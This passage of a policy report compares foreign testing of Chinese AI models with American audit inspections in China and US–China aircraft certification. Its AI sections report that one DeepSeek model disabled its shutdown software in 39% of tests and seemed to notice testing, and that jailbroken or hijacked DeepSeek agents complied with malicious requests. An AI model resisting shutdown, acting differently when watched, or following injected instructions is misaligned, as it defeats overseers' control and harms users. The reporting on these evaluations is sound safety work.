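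The European Commission says that most relevant providers have signed its code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to show compliance, and that its officials held technical talks with providers before enforcement began. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025. Chinese model makers also did not sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed by August 2026. Zhang Ying (2026) writes in *欧盟AI法案强制执行 中国大模型企业集体缺席透明度准则签署*, a commentary on Huxiu, that signing would help Chinese developers sell in Europe but might lead Beijing to restrict the export of their best models' weights, while staying out means higher compliance costs and no say in the rules.

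The Commission's leverage depends on what a developer has to lose in Europe. Zhang notes that Siemens has integrated Alibaba's Qwen models into its industrial software, which gives Alibaba a good reason to respond to the Commission. DeepSeek can publish weights without a European office or any European customers. The Commission could restrict the model's distribution, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Even if DeepSeek wanted to hand over internal documents, it might need permission under Chinese law.

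### Testing without permission

A government can download DeepSeek's weights and test them without anyone's permission. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the weights on its own machines.

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were much larger. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times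 as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

CAISI has since tested several other Chinese models, once jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Model and developer | Published | Capabilities | Safeguards and censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | December 2025 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
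| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | May 2026 | About 8 months behind the American frontier | No results |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released 6 months before it | Refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of 10 tasks in developing attacks |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot), with UK AISI | July 2026 | Well below the best American models at hacking | Did not prevent attempts at hacking |

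The V4 Pro evaluation shows why a foreign government would want its own results. DeepSeek reported that the model performed about as well as American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. On GPQA, a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a software test that CAISI had never published, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Results on unpublished tests are more trustworthy because developers can tune a model to public tests, or its training data can include the answers by accident. CAISI had also chosen its tests before seeing the results.

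CAISI combined the test results using a method from school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability of success is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). It rescales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. But a single ability score leaves out differences between subjects, and V4 Pro was nearly level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics and far behind in hacking.

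The Kimi K3 test was harder to arrange because Moonshot had not yet released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way the model was hosted limited which tests UK AISI and CAISI could run. In an attack on a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation had no defenders, so the results are evidence only about small and badly protected networks.

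### Objections to the American tests

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the September 2025 evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI", which made it look less like neutral science. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, a developer of open models, accuses the American government of conflating use of DeepSeek's app, which sends users' prompts to China, with running the weights on one's own computer, which sends DeepSeek nothing. The distinction is fair and matters for the national security warnings, but it doesn't affect the safeguard results, because CAISI ran the weights on its own machines.

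The safeguard comparisons did not always involve equivalent products. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the American models with the extra filters their developers use in the public versions, but tested GLM-5.2 without any added filters because anyone who downloads it can run it that way. The comparison is therefore useful for judging what a malicious user could do with the weights, but it is a poor guide to how careful Z.ai is with its own hosted chatbot. CAISI acknowledges that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results.

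Chinese critics also object to the purpose of such testing. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. The Chinese magazine Wenhua Zongheng published a translation of its report as *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). The introduction to the translation calls the report a product of confrontational thinking and says the supposed threats are used to lobby for suppressing China. A Chinese developer that shares this view would expect any test result it gives Washington to be used to argue for a ban.

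American politics also affects what the public learns from the tests. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security in August 2026 that CAISI had tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do. The same month, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship and asked about reports that officials had blocked other assessments.

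Some of the most useful criticism of DeepSeek now comes from China. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026 without funding or special access from the company. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after being warned of imminent shutdown. The rate fell to 2% when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in several other tests. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. The public results cover resistance to shutdown, a risk that the CAC's filing rules do not clearly require anyone to test.

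### What DeepSeek has published itself

DeepSeek publishes a lot about how it builds models and much less about their dangers. The main exception is its peer-reviewed paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in Nature in September 2025. The supplementary material includes results on public safety benchmarks and on DeepSeek's own test questions. The company rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o, and reported much better results when it added the filtering system from its hosted service.

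This admission is useful because people who download the weights do not get that filter. It also fits reasonably well with CAISI's finding that R1 is easy to misuse without one. But the paper appeared eight months after the model, so nobody could have used it to decide whether the release was safe.

Other Chinese developers do not necessarily publish more. Z.ai reported GLM-5.2's coding results at length, but CAISI found no results from the company on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacked instructions. Z.ai may have tested all of these privately.

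### What open weights cannot reveal

DeepSeek has not released its training data, so Hartford goes too far in crediting it with publishing enough for others to recreate its models from scratch. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found no proper account of how the company collects text from the web, and a question on DeepSeek's public code page asking for the name of its web crawler had gone unanswered. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that few developers anywhere share their training data and code. Without the training data, a tester who finds that a model contains dangerous information usually can't tell whether the developer tried to remove it, failed to notice it or put it there deliberately.

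The weights also contain no record of the developer's own tests. DeepSeek's staff may have seen V4 deceive them in a situation that no foreign tester has thought of. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ in behavior and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. An outside tester can rule out only the problems it looks for, whether the model is Chinese or American.

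Foreign testers also start late. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after Z.ai released the weights, when anyone could already have copied them. Foreign testers cannot test a model that a developer uses only for its own research. They may also lose some of their present access. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that analysts think Beijing may soon tighten its rules on releasing weights. If it does, foreign governments would have to test through the developer's service, where the company can see their questions and cut them off.

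Foreign authorities cannot detect incidents by examining the weights of DeepSeek's public models. If a criminal uses DeepSeek's hosted service to plan an attack, the evidence is in the company's server logs. The theft of an unreleased model does not change the public ones.

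## The 2022 agreement on American inspection of Chinese auditors

Since 2022, inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American regulator of auditors, have examined how accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong audit Chinese companies listed in New York. The inspectors read confidential records made in China, but foreign governments have no such access to DeepSeek's internal records.

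People who buy shares in a company rely on its published accounts, which an outside auditor has to check. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after frauds at Enron and other American companies, to check the auditors. Its inspectors spend much of their time on working papers, in which an auditor records what it checked, what evidence it found and what it concluded. If a company reports $50 million in the bank, the papers should show how the auditor confirmed this.

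Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the PCAOB and accept inspection, wherever the firm is based. The PCAOB inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for over a decade it could not properly inspect those in China. The PCAOB (2021) counted 15 firms in mainland China and Hong Kong that had recently signed audit reports for 191 public companies, worth about $1.9 trillion in total.

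### From the 2009 rules to the delisting law

In October 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued rules on foreign inspections. According to Lee (2022), in *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities*, a foreign regulator needed Chinese approval to inspect on the mainland. Even with approval, either Chinese officials had to lead the inspection or the foreign regulator had to rely on the results of a Chinese inspection, which were in effect an attestation.

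A 2013 memorandum provided limited access to audit documents for enforcement cases but did not provide for routine inspections. That July the CSRC said it was preparing to hand over one company's audit documents, according to Ropes & Gray's *Chinese Securities Regulator Announces Plans to Produce Documents* (2013), when more than 100 Chinese companies traded in the United States. In 2016 the two sides tried a pilot inspection of one mainland firm, but Lee writes that the PCAOB could not finish it because the Chinese authorities withheld some papers and blacked out parts of others, citing sensitive information and state secrets.

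Chinese officials described these years differently. In Caixin Global's *China Was Never an Obstacle to US Getting Audit Working Papers* (2020), the CSRC's chairman, Yi Huiman, said that Chinese law allowed foreign regulators to receive audit working papers if they did so through regulatory cooperation, and he proposed joint inspections. The CSRC also said it had already supplied papers for many companies, according to CGTN's *China securities authority* (2020).

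Both accounts can be true, since the CSRC handed over papers but controlled which ones. Flook's *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* quotes the PCAOB's complaint that Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing papers before its inspectors could see them. The PCAOB added that other countries had similar legal requirements, yet it had reached workable agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities. So it could accept a home regulator as an intermediary, provided that the papers reached its inspectors intact.

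The dispute became urgent in April 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. The Senate passed a delisting bill the next month, and it became law in December as the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act requires the SEC, the American securities regulator, to ban trading in companies if the PCAOB finds for three years in a row that a foreign government is preventing complete inspections of their auditors.

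The PCAOB's finding applies to a whole jurisdiction, as Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* points out. A Chinese company could not protect itself by choosing a more cooperative auditor in Shanghai. The Chinese government could put every company with a mainland auditor at risk by blocking the inspection of one sensitive audit.

The PCAOB made its first such finding in December 2021, so the ban could begin in 2024. In March 2022 the SEC began naming the companies at risk, and by November its final list had 165 companies.

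### Who may see what

The PCAOB, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed the Statement of Protocol on 26 August 2022. They did not publish it, reportedly at China's request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). Outsiders know the terms only from the summaries each side wrote for its own public.

According to the American summaries of the agreement, the PCAOB alone chooses which firms, audits and suspected violations to examine. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) says that it does so without consulting the Chinese authorities. The audit papers then pass through the CSRC, but nobody may remove or black out anything. Under special conditions, inspectors can view but not keep a limited set of "restricted data", such as personal information, though Miller Canfield notes that they can keep what they need to support a finding.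 They question the auditor's staff directly, and investigators can bring their own stenographers to make an English transcript. The PCAOB can pass all of this information to the SEC.

The CSRC explained the same agreement in a set of questions and answers. The blog post *China and the United States sign an agreement to remove the risk* (짘훈이다, 2022) gives a rough English translation. In it, the CSRC stresses that the terms bind both sides equally and that each will help the other as far as its own law permits. The table combines these answers with the comparisons by Lee and the Congressional Research Service.

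| Point | American description | Chinese description |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing firms and audits | The PCAOB decides alone | The two sides communicate and coordinate plans in advance |
| Working papers | Complete, with no redactions | Chinese regulators obtain them and pass them on |
| Interviews | Direct access to everyone involved in the audit | Chinese officials take part and assist |
| Sensitive data | View-only for some, and the PCAOB may keep what it needs | Special procedures, under Chinese data and privacy laws |
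| Target | Auditors, but the SEC may use the information for all its purposes | Auditors, not the companies they audit |
| Reciprocity | Hardly mentioned | Central principle, with China free to seek inspections in the United States |

Most of these descriptions are compatible. The PCAOB can decide alone which audit to inspect and then coordinate dates and rooms with the CSRC, and an inspector can question an accountant directly while a Chinese official listens. But a junior accountant in Shanghai might say less about a state-owned client with a Chinese regulator present.

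The two descriptions conflict more seriously on the law. The American side wanted everything in the audit papers, whereas the Chinese side promised help within Chinese law, which includes Article 36 of the Data Security Law and the state secrets rules. It would become clear only in practice whether inspectors would get complete papers or only what Chinese law permitted. Erica Williams, the PCAOB's chair at the time, said much the same when the agreement was signed.

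### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong between September and November 2022. The Congressional Research Service had warned that keeping the inspectors in Hong Kong kept them at a distance and might let China control what they saw. The arrangement was still a large concession by the Chinese government, which had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection, according to the South China Morning Post's *US regulators complete inspection*.

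The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the results describes how the board tested the agreement. It chose two firms, KPMG Huazhen on the mainland and PwC in Hong Kong, and looked for the kinds of audits that China had previously refused to show, including those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries. Inspectors began with five audits, later added two in which the firms had done work for another auditor, and picked an eighth after one firm disclosed new information on the first day. They read thousands of pages and asked for copies in two batches, halfway through and at the end, to see whether the Chinese authorities would meet the deadlines. The authorities met both.

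Investigations ran alongside the inspections. On 22 August, four days before the signing, PCAOB staff gave the CSRC a list of witnesses, and the CSRC arranged for them to appear. The last testimony ended on 11 November, as planned. On 15 December the PCAOB's board voted that it had complete access and withdrew the 2021 findings, restarting the three-year count.

The CSRC's statement that month, carried by Mondo Visione, said the two sides had set their plans after thorough communication and respected both countries' laws. The PCAOB said Chinese authorities had no influence on its choices. The two regulators had not settled this difference in wording, but the PCAOB had received everything it asked for.

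That is good evidence about access to existing papers, but weaker evidence about what companies let their auditors write down. The CSRC maintains that working papers generally contain no state secrets, and in *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight*, Davis Polk expects companies to decide which sensitive information their auditors receive. A company could therefore keep a secret from the PCAOB by withholding it from its auditor, with no need to redact the working papers. If it withheld too much, though, the auditor would lack evidence for its conclusions, and an inspector should notice that.

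### What the inspectors found

The PCAOB published its first reports on the two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, in May 2023. Nicodemus reported in Compliance Week that the PCAOB found deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits it inspected and three of the four PwC Hong Kong audits, and called these rates unacceptable. A deficiency here means that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, though the company's accounts may still be right.

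Finding problems in seven of eight audits is a bad result, but the sample is tiny, and the PCAOB had deliberately chosen difficult audits. It also said that the number and type of problems resembled those from its first inspections in other countries. Gensler, the SEC's chair at the time, had already warned that the finding of complete access was not a judgment on audit quality.

The first penalties followed in November 2023, when the PCAOB fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. Most of the money came from PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms, where large numbers of staff had shared answers to tests in compulsory training on American auditing. Williams said in *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms* that both PwC cases came directly from what inspectors had learned the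 year before. This is probably the best single argument for inspection over attestation, since no certificate about PwC's audits would have disclosed the cheating.

The Chinese authorities can be much harsher when they choose. In September 2024 they fined PwC's mainland firm 441 million yuan, about $62 million, and suspended it for six months over its audits of the property developer Evergrande.

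### Access in 2025 and 2026

The PCAOB was still using its access in July 2025. On Williams's last day as chair, it permanently barred a Hong Kong firm, Centurion ZD, and its only partner over audit work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

China had meanwhile written its own version of the terms into domestic rules. Caixin Global's *Accounting Firms in China Required to Store Audit Data on Mainland* (2024) describes three conditions for sending working papers abroad. Inspections must be reciprocal, cover only the agreed types of company, and follow the agreed methods, including Chinese participation in interviews. Chinese officials can cite these conditions if they want to refuse a later request.

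The SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, has been less satisfied than Williams was. In February 2026 he told the Senate that a newly appointed PCAOB board would examine whether access to Chinese companies' auditors was "robust" (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). The board would also look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, according to Roland's *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026). Neither report identifies a document that China withheld or an inspection it blocked.

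Enforcement slowed under the new board for auditors generally, not only for Chinese firms. The PCAOB's order of 21 July 2026 against a Hong Kong firm was the first it had posted against any auditor since January, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues First Enforcement Order Since January*.

In October 2026 the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched its inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the heads of the CSRC and a deputy finance minister in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) calls it the first visit to the mainland by a PCAOB head since the agreement took effect, and reports the American position that inspection standards there will not be lowered. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) presents the visit as part of an effort to sustain the agreement. The inspectors have moved from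 Hong Kong to the mainland, which the Congressional Research Service had not expected China to allow.

The PCAOB has not renewed its finding that China obstructs its inspections, but it could do so at any time. Congress strengthened that threat in December 2022 by cutting the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

### Why China agreed

The main change between the 2016 pilot, which failed, and the 2022 agreement was the delisting law. Both covered a narrow subject and kept the CSRC involved, which in 2022 let Chinese officials say that nobody had gone around them.

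The timing supports this. The SEC began naming companies in March 2022, and the PCAOB opened three investigations of Chinese and Hong Kong firms the same month. In April, four months before the agreement, the CSRC started helping with the document requests. The Chinese authorities also published draft rules that month that dropped the old requirement for Chinese-led inspections, as Davis Polk noted. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the law had probably prompted China to settle. The PCAOB says so more firmly, although it has an obvious incentive to credit Congress.

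The law worked partly because its penalties fell on Chinese companies. About 200 of them, worth $1.3 trillion, were listed in the United States and had good reason to want their government to compromise. Congress had also fixed the deadline by statute, so American negotiators could not easily trade it away, and Chinese negotiators could not expect to gain by waiting.

China also reduced what it had to reveal. Two weeks before the signing, five of its largest state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. WilmerHale's *Three Reasons the PCAOB’s Agreement With China May Not Have Changed the Landscape* (2022) suggested that China might become more permissive once the companies with the most sensitive data had left, but also noted that the PCAOB could still request their past audits. The agreement therefore shows that China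 will open commercially valuable records under pressure. It reveals much less about whether China would open records it considers vital to security, because China seems to have preferred to give up the listings.

### The difference with AI

The United States has less leverage over Chinese AI developers than it had over Chinese companies listed in New York, which valued their listings and could lose them. Alibaba still has a New York listing, but DeepSeek is privately owned and releases its model weights for free. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it can't threaten to start. It could offer to allow more sales in exchange for access, but that would be far more controversial than letting companies keep their listings.

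Chinese auditors had also registered with the PCAOB and agreed to follow American auditing standards, which PCAOB inspectors used to check their work. Chinese AI developers have not registered with any American regulator, and there is no equally settled standard for testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

Records of AI tests are more sensitive than audit files. The CSRC could plausibly say that a file about a company's revenues contained no state secrets, but that would be harder to say of a record of how a model broke into a simulated power grid. View-only access would also help less, because an inspector will forget most of a list of customers' names but may remember a new hacking technique well enough to use it.

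In July 2026 a delegation from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou, and some of China's leading technology companies declined to meet it. Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, notes that the delegation arrived as the United States was accusing the developer Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models. Wang (2026), in the Chinese state media commentary *The Uninvited Inspectors*, points out that the commission had recently urged tighter export controls and more sanctions on China.

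The commission had no inspection powers, and the companies risked little by refusing, so their refusal is poor evidence of how they would treat a regulator that could shut them out of a market. The Chinese government would also expect reciprocity, as it did with auditors. Washington gave up little by promising this in 2022, when few American audit firms had work that Chinese regulators needed to inspect. In AI, reciprocity could mean Chinese officials asking to read OpenAI's unpublished test results.

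## How the United States and China recognise each other's aircraft certificates

Under the audit agreement, American inspectors check Chinese auditors' work themselves. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) sometimes accept each other's findings without checking them. The CAAC is separate from the CAC.

### Certification and validation

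Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft, the regulator in the manufacturer's country has to issue a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the safety rules. The manufacturer shows, by calculation or testing, that the design complies with each rule. Many tests have clear results. For example, a full load of passengers must be able to get out of a large airliner within 90 seconds through half the exits. The process usually takes five to seven years for a large aircraft, according to *From idea to the sky*, published by the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA).

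A foreign regulator then has to approve the design before its own airlines can use it, a step called validation. It normally reviews the design in general, picks out the points that are new or risky, and relies on the home regulator for the rest. Airbus (2019) said that it applies for validation up to two years before the first delivery, and that foreign officials may come to Toulouse for a briefing and to choose what to examine. They may negotiate with Airbus over what it shares.

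### Three decades of preparation

The FAA and the CAAC signed a memorandum on technical cooperation in March 1986 (United Nations, *No. 39959. United States of America and China*, 2005). An airworthiness agreement followed in 1991, and the first procedures for using it followed in 1995.

The current agreement, published by the FAA as *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America*, dates from October 2005. It required the two regulators to assess each other's standards and systems in six areas, including aircraft design, maintenance and pilot training. If they found the systems in one area "sufficiently equivalent or compatible", they could write procedures for accepting each other's findings there, but signing the agreement did not itself oblige either side to accept any findings.

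The procedures for aircraft design took another 12 years, according to AVweb's *US, China Move To Accept Aircraft Certification*. The FAA (2018) described the work behind them as a joint review of the certification system that lasted several years. It also described "shadow certification", in which FAA staff watch a foreign regulator certify an aircraft under its own rules. The FAA shadowed the CAAC's certification of the ARJ21, a Chinese regional jet. The jet entered service in China in 2016, but the FAA had still not certified it by 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

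Both sides had money at stake. According to AVweb, China wanted international credibility for its aircraft and the United States wanted to keep its access to the Chinese market. In 2005 the American government paid for some of the early cooperation with a $1.266 million grant, which AviationPros' *U.S., China Sign Aviation Cooperation Agreement* (2005) describes as partly intended to promote trade. By the time of the last negotiations, China had begun to develop its own replacement-parts industry, and AVM Magazine reports that the CAAC asked the United States to start accepting Chinese parts.

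### The 2017 procedures

The FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017) set out four levels of checking. The level depends on what the manufacturer wants approved and on 15 "safety elements", such as new technology, an exemption from a rule, or a known problem with similar aircraft.

| Level | Typical case | What the second regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor design changes, many repairs and replacement parts | Nothing, since the first approval counts as its own |
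| Streamlined validation | A bigger change that involves none of the safety elements | Checks the paperwork and approves within 35 working days |
| Limited technical validation | A kind of product it has seen before, with at least one safety element | Reviews the affected points |
| Full technical validation | The first application for a kind of product | Decides for itself what to review |

In a technical validation, the second regulator writes a work plan listing what it will examine and how closely. In a limited validation, it has to justify reading even a single test report, and the home regulator can hold it to the plan. The second regulator's own managers must approve any later request for more. This protects manufacturers against officials who want to look through a competitor's files.

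All applications go through the home regulator. Each one includes a checklist showing how the design meets each rule, a list of the main drawings, the manuals, weight data, and papers on any difficult points that came up during the original certification. The home regulator also signs a one-sentence statement that the design complies with the other country's rules. The CAAC therefore has to know American rules well enough to certify designs against them. If the two regulators disagree about what a rule means, the one that wrote it decides.

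Neither regulator may show a manufacturer's confidential data to anyone but its own employees without the owner's written consent. This gives a Chinese manufacturer some protection against its files reaching Boeing or the Pentagon. The manufacturer also has an obvious office to ask for permission to send its files abroad, whereas an AI developer has no obvious office to ask under Article 36 of the Data Security Law.

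The procedures declare "mutual confidence and trust" between the regulators, but the FAA had much less confidence in Chinese findings on some subjects than on others. Its *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building* (November 2017) lists the subjects on which it wanted more evidence before relying on those findings. For large airliners, these included all the rules on flight performance, handling and wiring, and most of those on engines and equipment. The FAA was more willing to rely on the CAAC for emergency exits and cabin fire protection. For helicopters and engines, it planned a full review of the first Chinese application.

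To remove a subject from the list, the CAAC has to show that the FAA rarely finds gaps in its work on that subject. To add one, the FAA has to show that gaps are becoming more common. The regulators also audit samples of each other's approvals, mostly on paper but with visits if the results look bad. They tell each other about changes in rules, organisation and key staff.

After approval, each regulator must still tell the other about every known unsafe condition in its own country's aircraft and how to fix it. If asked, it must also supply defect reports and the status of its investigations. The second regulator can request design data when it needs them to resolve a safety problem, and has the final say over aircraft registered in its own country. It can suspend or revoke its own approval, and either side can end the procedures with 60 days' notice.

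### China grounds the 737 MAX

The CAAC validated Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 based on the FAA's certification. A MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and another MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

The next day, 11 March, the CAAC ordered Chinese airlines to stop flying the MAX by 6 p.m., pointing out that both aircraft were nearly new and had crashed soon after take-off. Chinese airlines had 96 of them, about a quarter of the world's fleet. The same day, the FAA told other regulators that the MAX was still airworthy. Indonesia, Singapore, the EU and many others grounded it anyway, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

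China had not broken the agreement. Under the 2017 procedures, each regulator should consult the other before issuing its own safety order, but it does not need the other's consent. But the CAAC was no longer willing to rely on the FAA's assurances, and later evidence suggests that it was right.

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave false readings. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and the FAA had left much of its assessment to Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf. Under the 2017 procedures, the CAAC was to give such employees' findings the same weight as the FAA's own.

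The FAA then asked foreign regulators to help review how it had certified the aircraft. Experts from the CAAC and eight other authorities joined a panel, which reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments and had not assessed the system as a whole. The CAAC had therefore accepted a certificate from a regulator that did not fully understand the aircraft. A full set of FAA test reports might not have helped the CAAC much, because some of the important information had never reached the FAA in a usable form.

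The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020. The revised software compares two angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and it can't push harder than the pilots can pull. Airlines also had to reroute some wiring and train their pilots in a simulator. EASA gave its own approval in January 2021.

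The CAAC required that it approve the design changes itself, that pilots be properly retrained, and that the accident investigations reach clear conclusions and the changes address them. Boeing sent a MAX to China for test flights in August 2021. On 2 December the CAAC issued a directive requiring the changes to the aircraft and new pilot training. The directive also listed the systems that must work before each departure. Commercial flights did not resume until 13 January 2023, and Boeing delivered its first new MAX to China in almost five years in January 2024.

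It is hard to say how much of this delay was about safety. China's technical demands were close to the FAA's, so the extra year before approval and the further year before passengers boarded look long, and relations with Washington were bad. But the pandemic had emptied Chinese flights, so airlines had little need for the aircraft, and the final Ethiopian report came out only in December 2022. A regulator with the power to make its own safety checks can also use that power to put pressure on a foreign government, and outsiders will find it difficult to tell which it is doing.

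### The C919 in Shanghai

The CAAC certified the C919, China's competitor to the 737 and the Airbus A320, in September 2022, and the plane carried its first paying passengers in May 2023. Comac, its state-owned manufacturer, had delivered 37 to Chinese airlines by July 2026. Neither the FAA nor EASA has certified it. EASA is conducting the active review under an EU–China agreement that appoints EASA and the CAAC as each side's "technical agent" (text available from the Council of the EU).

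EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, said in April 2025 that certifying the C919 should take three to six years, which would mean 2028 at the earliest. According to a Reuters report in Business Recorder, EASA has to validate the design and components as well as fly the aircraft. EASA's test pilots had begun flying it in Shanghai by January 2026. Their flights included deliberate stalls and spins, which produce data that EASA can compare with its specifications. The flights are part of the third of EASA's four stages, in which a manufacturer demonstrates compliance. *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the flights were nearly finished, citing two unnamed sources who cautioned that certification was not imminent.

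EASA's staff have done their own checks rather than rely on a file from Beijing. According to Air Data News, they have been in Shanghai nearly permanently, running ground evaluations and test flights, and the CAAC has enlisted Chinese airlines to help. Inspectors should also get evidence from aircraft in service. The first C919s went in for deep maintenance in June, and Chen (2026), in *China’s first C919s get critical ‘C-checks’ as European regulators watch*, expected this to provide data on the aircraft's durability. The first validation of a new kind of aircraft thus involves a good deal of inspection, and regulators save work mainly on later aircraft and modifications.

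EASA's approval will also cover a particular version of the aircraft. The C919 uses engines from an American-French joint venture, and in 2025 the Trump administration temporarily blocked their export to China. 于 (2026) reports in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* that a Chinese replacement could be certified in 2027 or 2028. Changing the engine counts as a major design change, so engineers would have to show again that the structure can take the loads and that the engine works with the flight controls.

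China may have tried to hurry EASA's approval of the C919. Airbus said in April 2026 that an "administrative topic" had held up almost 20 aircraft bound for China, and its first-quarter deliveries were the lowest since 2009. Reuters' *China stalls Airbus approvals to pressure Europe on homegrown Chinese jets* relayed a Bloomberg report that the CAAC had withheld final approvals for the aircraft to show its impatience over the C919. Reuters' *Airbus delivered 81 jets in May after China logjam eases* (2026) later cited two people familiar with the matter who said much the same. EASA said its work was progressing with China's full cooperation. If the report is accurate, the CAAC withheld approval of safe Airbus aircraft to press EASA to approve the C919, and EASA will have to convince airlines that it did not give in.

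Comac has meanwhile sought approval elsewhere, mostly for the ARJ21, now called the C909. Indonesia required evacuation demonstrations and 100 hours of proving flights before a local airline could use it, according to *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026). Laos and Brunei have also accepted the C909, and in November 2026 Thailand signed a memorandum on accepting Chinese-approved aviation products. These approvals are worth less commercially than one from EASA or the FAA, because other regulators use those two as a reference. Malaysia's main airline group is interested in the C919 but would prefer it to have Western certification, according to *China’s C919 on Malaysia Airlines’ radar, but Western certification preferred* (Chen, 2026).

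### What made recognition possible

The two regulators started from similar rules. Both countries belong to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets minimum standards for aircraft. ICAO's rules make the country that designed an aircraft responsible for resolving safety problems in its design. China's detailed regulations closely follow the American ones, including their numbering. Both cover large airliners in Part 25, for example, so Chinese and American engineers can discuss the same paragraph.

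The two regulators could also measure most of what they cared about. If the CAAC reports that an engine kept running after it swallowed a bird of a given weight, the FAA can watch a similar test and check whether the result is the same. Some risks are harder to judge, including that of MCAS, which depended on how startled pilots would react to several alarms at once.

Each side then learned which of the other's findings to trust through years of joint work. Trade gave them a reason to do this technical work but could not replace it, as the ARJ21 shows.

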